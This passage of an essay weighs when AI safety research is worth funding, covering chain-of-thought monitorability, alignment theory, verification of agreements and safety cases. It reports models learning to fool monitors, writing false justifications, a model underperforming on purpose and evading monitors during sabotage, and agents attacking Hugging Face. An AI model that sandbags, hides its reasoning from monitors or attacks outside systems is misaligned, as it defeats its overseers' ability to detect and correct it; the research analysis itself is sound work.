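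This reward needs no human-labelled examples and no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may just learn to fool it. Training with this reward made all three models easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

A weakness of the reward is that reasoning can predict an answer without revealing why the model chose it. A model that always invents a respectable justification for the answer it is about to give could earn a high reward. The three flaws also came from training, and more training may not undo a loss caused by a model's basic design.

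The paper came out in October 2026, so it is too early to judge its influence. But it could still guide companies' decisions, since any company could add such a stage before releasing its next model. For a company considering this, one large test on a commercial model would be more useful than ten more small tests.

The case for starting early is weaker for experimenting on flawed models than for building them. In the August study of ten alignment failures, AI agents already did well at short, scored experiments. A funder could therefore pay people to build a varied, realistic collection of flawed models now and leave much of the testing to AI.

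### Keeping written reasoning informative

Companies can read a model's chain of thought to see whether it intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Mikulik and a large group of colleagues called this a promising but imperfect safety method. They warned that the ability to do this may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Several OpenAI researchers were co-authors, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Gizmodo.

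At first, the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise a bad intention either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning only 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters, and most of the models tested stayed below 10%.

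Six months later OpenAI reported a decline. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while committing sabotage. OpenAI added that these results came mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

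In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning silently, and some design changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers concluded that scaling towards more intelligent systems would make models' chains of thought harder to monitor, though they called both measures imperfect.

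In the March study, by contrast, one kind of reinforcement learning had reduced control more than tenfold. A company that relied on that finding to plan its training would have had to reconsider within eight months. But tests for control remain useful after any particular score is out of date, because researchers can run them on each new model. For this line of research, a funder should therefore prefer reusable tests to one-off findings.

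Some design choices may be hard to reverse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. The experts who objected mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

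Companies could agree to avoid a less readable model design much more easily before any of them had adopted it. Suppose the design makes models 20% cheaper to run. Before anyone uses it, every company gives up the same potential saving by avoiding it. Once one company has built its products on the design, it would have to train a replacement and either raise its prices or accept lower profits, while its rivals would want to keep the option of catching up. Early findings are valuable here, even though they date quickly, because they can reach companies before they commit to a design.

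Bakker and Anwar's results weaken this argument a little. If extra training can restore readable reasoning, mistakes in training may be easy to correct. But restoring readable reasoning could require a new model if it was lost because of the model's design, and would require an agreement if it was lost because of competition.

Readable reasoning also has limits as a safeguard. In one British government test, a monitoring model missed more violations when it was given the full reasoning and the record of actions than when it was given only the record, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). People therefore need to learn when to trust the reasoning, as well as preserve it.

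### Theory of alignment

Theory is the most sequential of the seven lines, for the reasons Soares gave, and the hardest to check. Researchers can get results from an experiment on a flawed model within weeks, but several people can spend years working from a wrong concept before anyone notices.

MIRI and Resolution, the organisations closest to this work, disagree more about how much can be done before the deadline than about whether theory would be useful. MIRI has mostly given up on finding technical solutions in time, while Resolution hopes that AI can do much of the work.

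AI doesn't yet seem ready to judge the philosophical arguments in alignment theory. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A computer can sometimes check the field's mathematical proofs, but not whether the definitions in them capture what people care about.

A hypothetical funder can combine these considerations. Suppose a theoretical programme has a 50% chance of pointing in a useful direction. People have a 40% chance of finishing it in time. If they don't, there is a 20% chance that somebody will have AI systems continue it successfully:

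0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.26

If AI arrives sooner, leaving people only a 10% chance of finishing, the figure falls to 0.14. But if the researchers explain their work well enough to raise the chance of a successful handover to 60%, the figure goes back up to 0.32. It is therefore especially worthwhile to explain an unfinished theory clearly, rather than extend it, when timelines are short.

These figures are too uncertain to determine how much theory the field should fund. They do support funding a few small programmes rather than one large one, because the main risk is pursuing a wrong direction, and adding people to the same idea doesn't reduce that risk. A funder could also require each programme to publish an annual statement of the open problems that an outsider or an AI system could take up.

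### Verifying agreements about AI

Governments or companies might agree to limit how they develop AI, but each would want to know whether the others were complying. Technical verification gives them ways to find out. Inspectors might count the specialised chips in a data centre, measure its electricity use, or examine the chips' records of their activity. The inspectors would need to do this without learning trade or military secrets.

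Hardware takes years to develop and deploy. Suppose engineers need two years to design a tamper-resistant record-keeper for chips and let rival governments try to break it, then another year to prepare for manufacturing. If the number of chips in use doubles annually, chips with the feature make up half of the total after one more year, even if nobody replaces an old one. The whole process takes four years, so anyone who wants the system working by the end of 2030 has to start now. AI might halve the design time, which would save a year, but factories and rival governments would probably not speed up as much.

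Rapid growth in the number of chips shortens the wait in this example. If the number grew by only 20% a year and nobody replaced old chips, reaching half would take almost four years of shipments. A slowdown in AI spending would therefore lengthen the wait just when an agreement might seem easier to reach.

Institutions can take longer to develop than hardware. In 1976, an international group of scientists began studying how to use earthquake sensors around the world to detect nuclear tests. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature twenty years later, and it still hasn't entered into force. Its monitoring network has nevertheless detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The early research kept its value through decades of political delay because the physics of explosions didn't change.

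Research on AI verification is more likely to lose its value as conditions change. A method for inspecting large data centres would be much less useful if companies learned to train advanced models across many small sites. Even a method that was ready on time could go unused if governments never reached an agreement. If an agreement has a 20% chance without verification, and verification would double that chance, the research adds 20 percentage points. If verification matters only after leaders have decided to cooperate, it adds little to the chance of an agreement but may determine whether the agreement holds.

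On balance, verification meets the criteria better than any other line in the table. It has several stages, AI can shorten only some of them, and spending more later can't make up for lost years. Verification is weakest in the first column, because the decision it would guide may never arise.

### Safety cases and strategy research

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used them for decades. The argument might be that an AI model can't cause a certain harm, or that monitors would detect an attempt.

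Part of METR's assessment of GPT-5 shows how such an argument works. METR wanted to know whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests, which would make its measured abilities misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading.

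The same argument would be weaker for Astra, because in OpenAI's tests Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases. If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, those cases therefore weaken, even though the rest of the argument may look unchanged. If a case depends on four independent claims, and each has a 90% chance of remaining true for the next model, the whole case has only a 66% chance of still holding.

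Researchers can usefully work out now which claims safety cases depend on, what evidence would show that a claim no longer holds, and how to train reviewers who don't work for the developer. This work guides a decision each time a company releases a model, and it can help other researchers decide which tests to build next. It makes little sense, though, to write a complete safety case now for a model of the 2030s.

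Strategy research has the opposite problem, since it can matter a great deal but often has no particular user. The amount of work it could direct is growing. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. A study that better directed a fixed share of that work would have been 77% more valuable in September than in January.

However, OpenAI says that growth picked up significantly after the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident may have moved more researchers in two months than essays on priorities had in years. Strategy researchers can prepare for similar moments by writing plans before leaders want them. If such an incident has a 30% chance of happening each year, and a plan stays relevant for three years, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will happen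 in that time.

Measurement is another promising area for research. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to help set the pace of AI development. Somebody has to work out what a company or regulator should do when perplexity falls to a certain level. Unlike most strategy questions, this one has an identifiable user and bears on a decision that is still open.

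### Repairing one released model

A company that discovers a harmful fault in a released model should usually fix it at once, even though the repair does badly on all five questions. The company has a duty to prevent harm to the people using its product, and it may be the only one with the access needed to fix the fault. The questions are about when research is worth starting, not how much the work matters or who has a duty to do it.

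Suppose a fault in an AI model causes 50 serious harms a month, and the company that runs it will retire the model in six months. Two engineers would prevent nearly 300 harms if they fixed the fault within a week, but none if they waited a year. A charitable funder would normally have no reason to pay for the fix, because the company should.

Engineers can preserve part of the work of repairing a model by turning each known fault into a permanent test. OpenAI, for example, says it tested Astra against jailbreaks that people had found in earlier testing periods. An extra hour spent recording a fault may help with every later model.

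### Where assessors would disagree

Several rows depend on when AI is expected to automate research. Someone who expects this in 2028 would give theory and verification little credit for being sequential, because neither would be ready. With Ord's median of 2038, there is time to finish both, and measurements of current capabilities look less important. The rows for readable reasoning and safety cases change least, because companies face decisions about both every few months on either forecast.

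People also disagree about what AI can do. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up research considerably, while Naam's figures suggest that it struggles to reliably complete most real tasks longer than a few minutes. Both can be right, because a company can benefit from an unreliable assistant when its staff notice the failures. OpenAI estimates that by October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. An assessor thinking of monitoring would leave experiments to AI much sooner than one thinking of writing that software.

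The history of written reasoning can also be read two ways. A pessimist could point out that OpenAI released a less readable model fourteen months after its own researchers signed a warning, which suggests that such research doesn't change decisions when money is at stake. An optimist could reply that OpenAI measured the decline, published it and called preserving readability a core goal. On that view, companies have to account for readability because of the warning. The next generation of models will be a better test. If companies reject a profitable design because its reasoning would be unreadable, the optimist's answer in the table is right.

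Assessors may also be judging different things under the same name. For capability measurement, one person might be judging a single result that will be out of date within months, and another the staff who know how to build the next set of tasks. A funder can avoid this confusion by filling in the table for a specific grant instead of a whole line of research. She could ask three people with different timelines to fill it in separately, then discuss the cells where their disagreement affects whether she funds the work this year.
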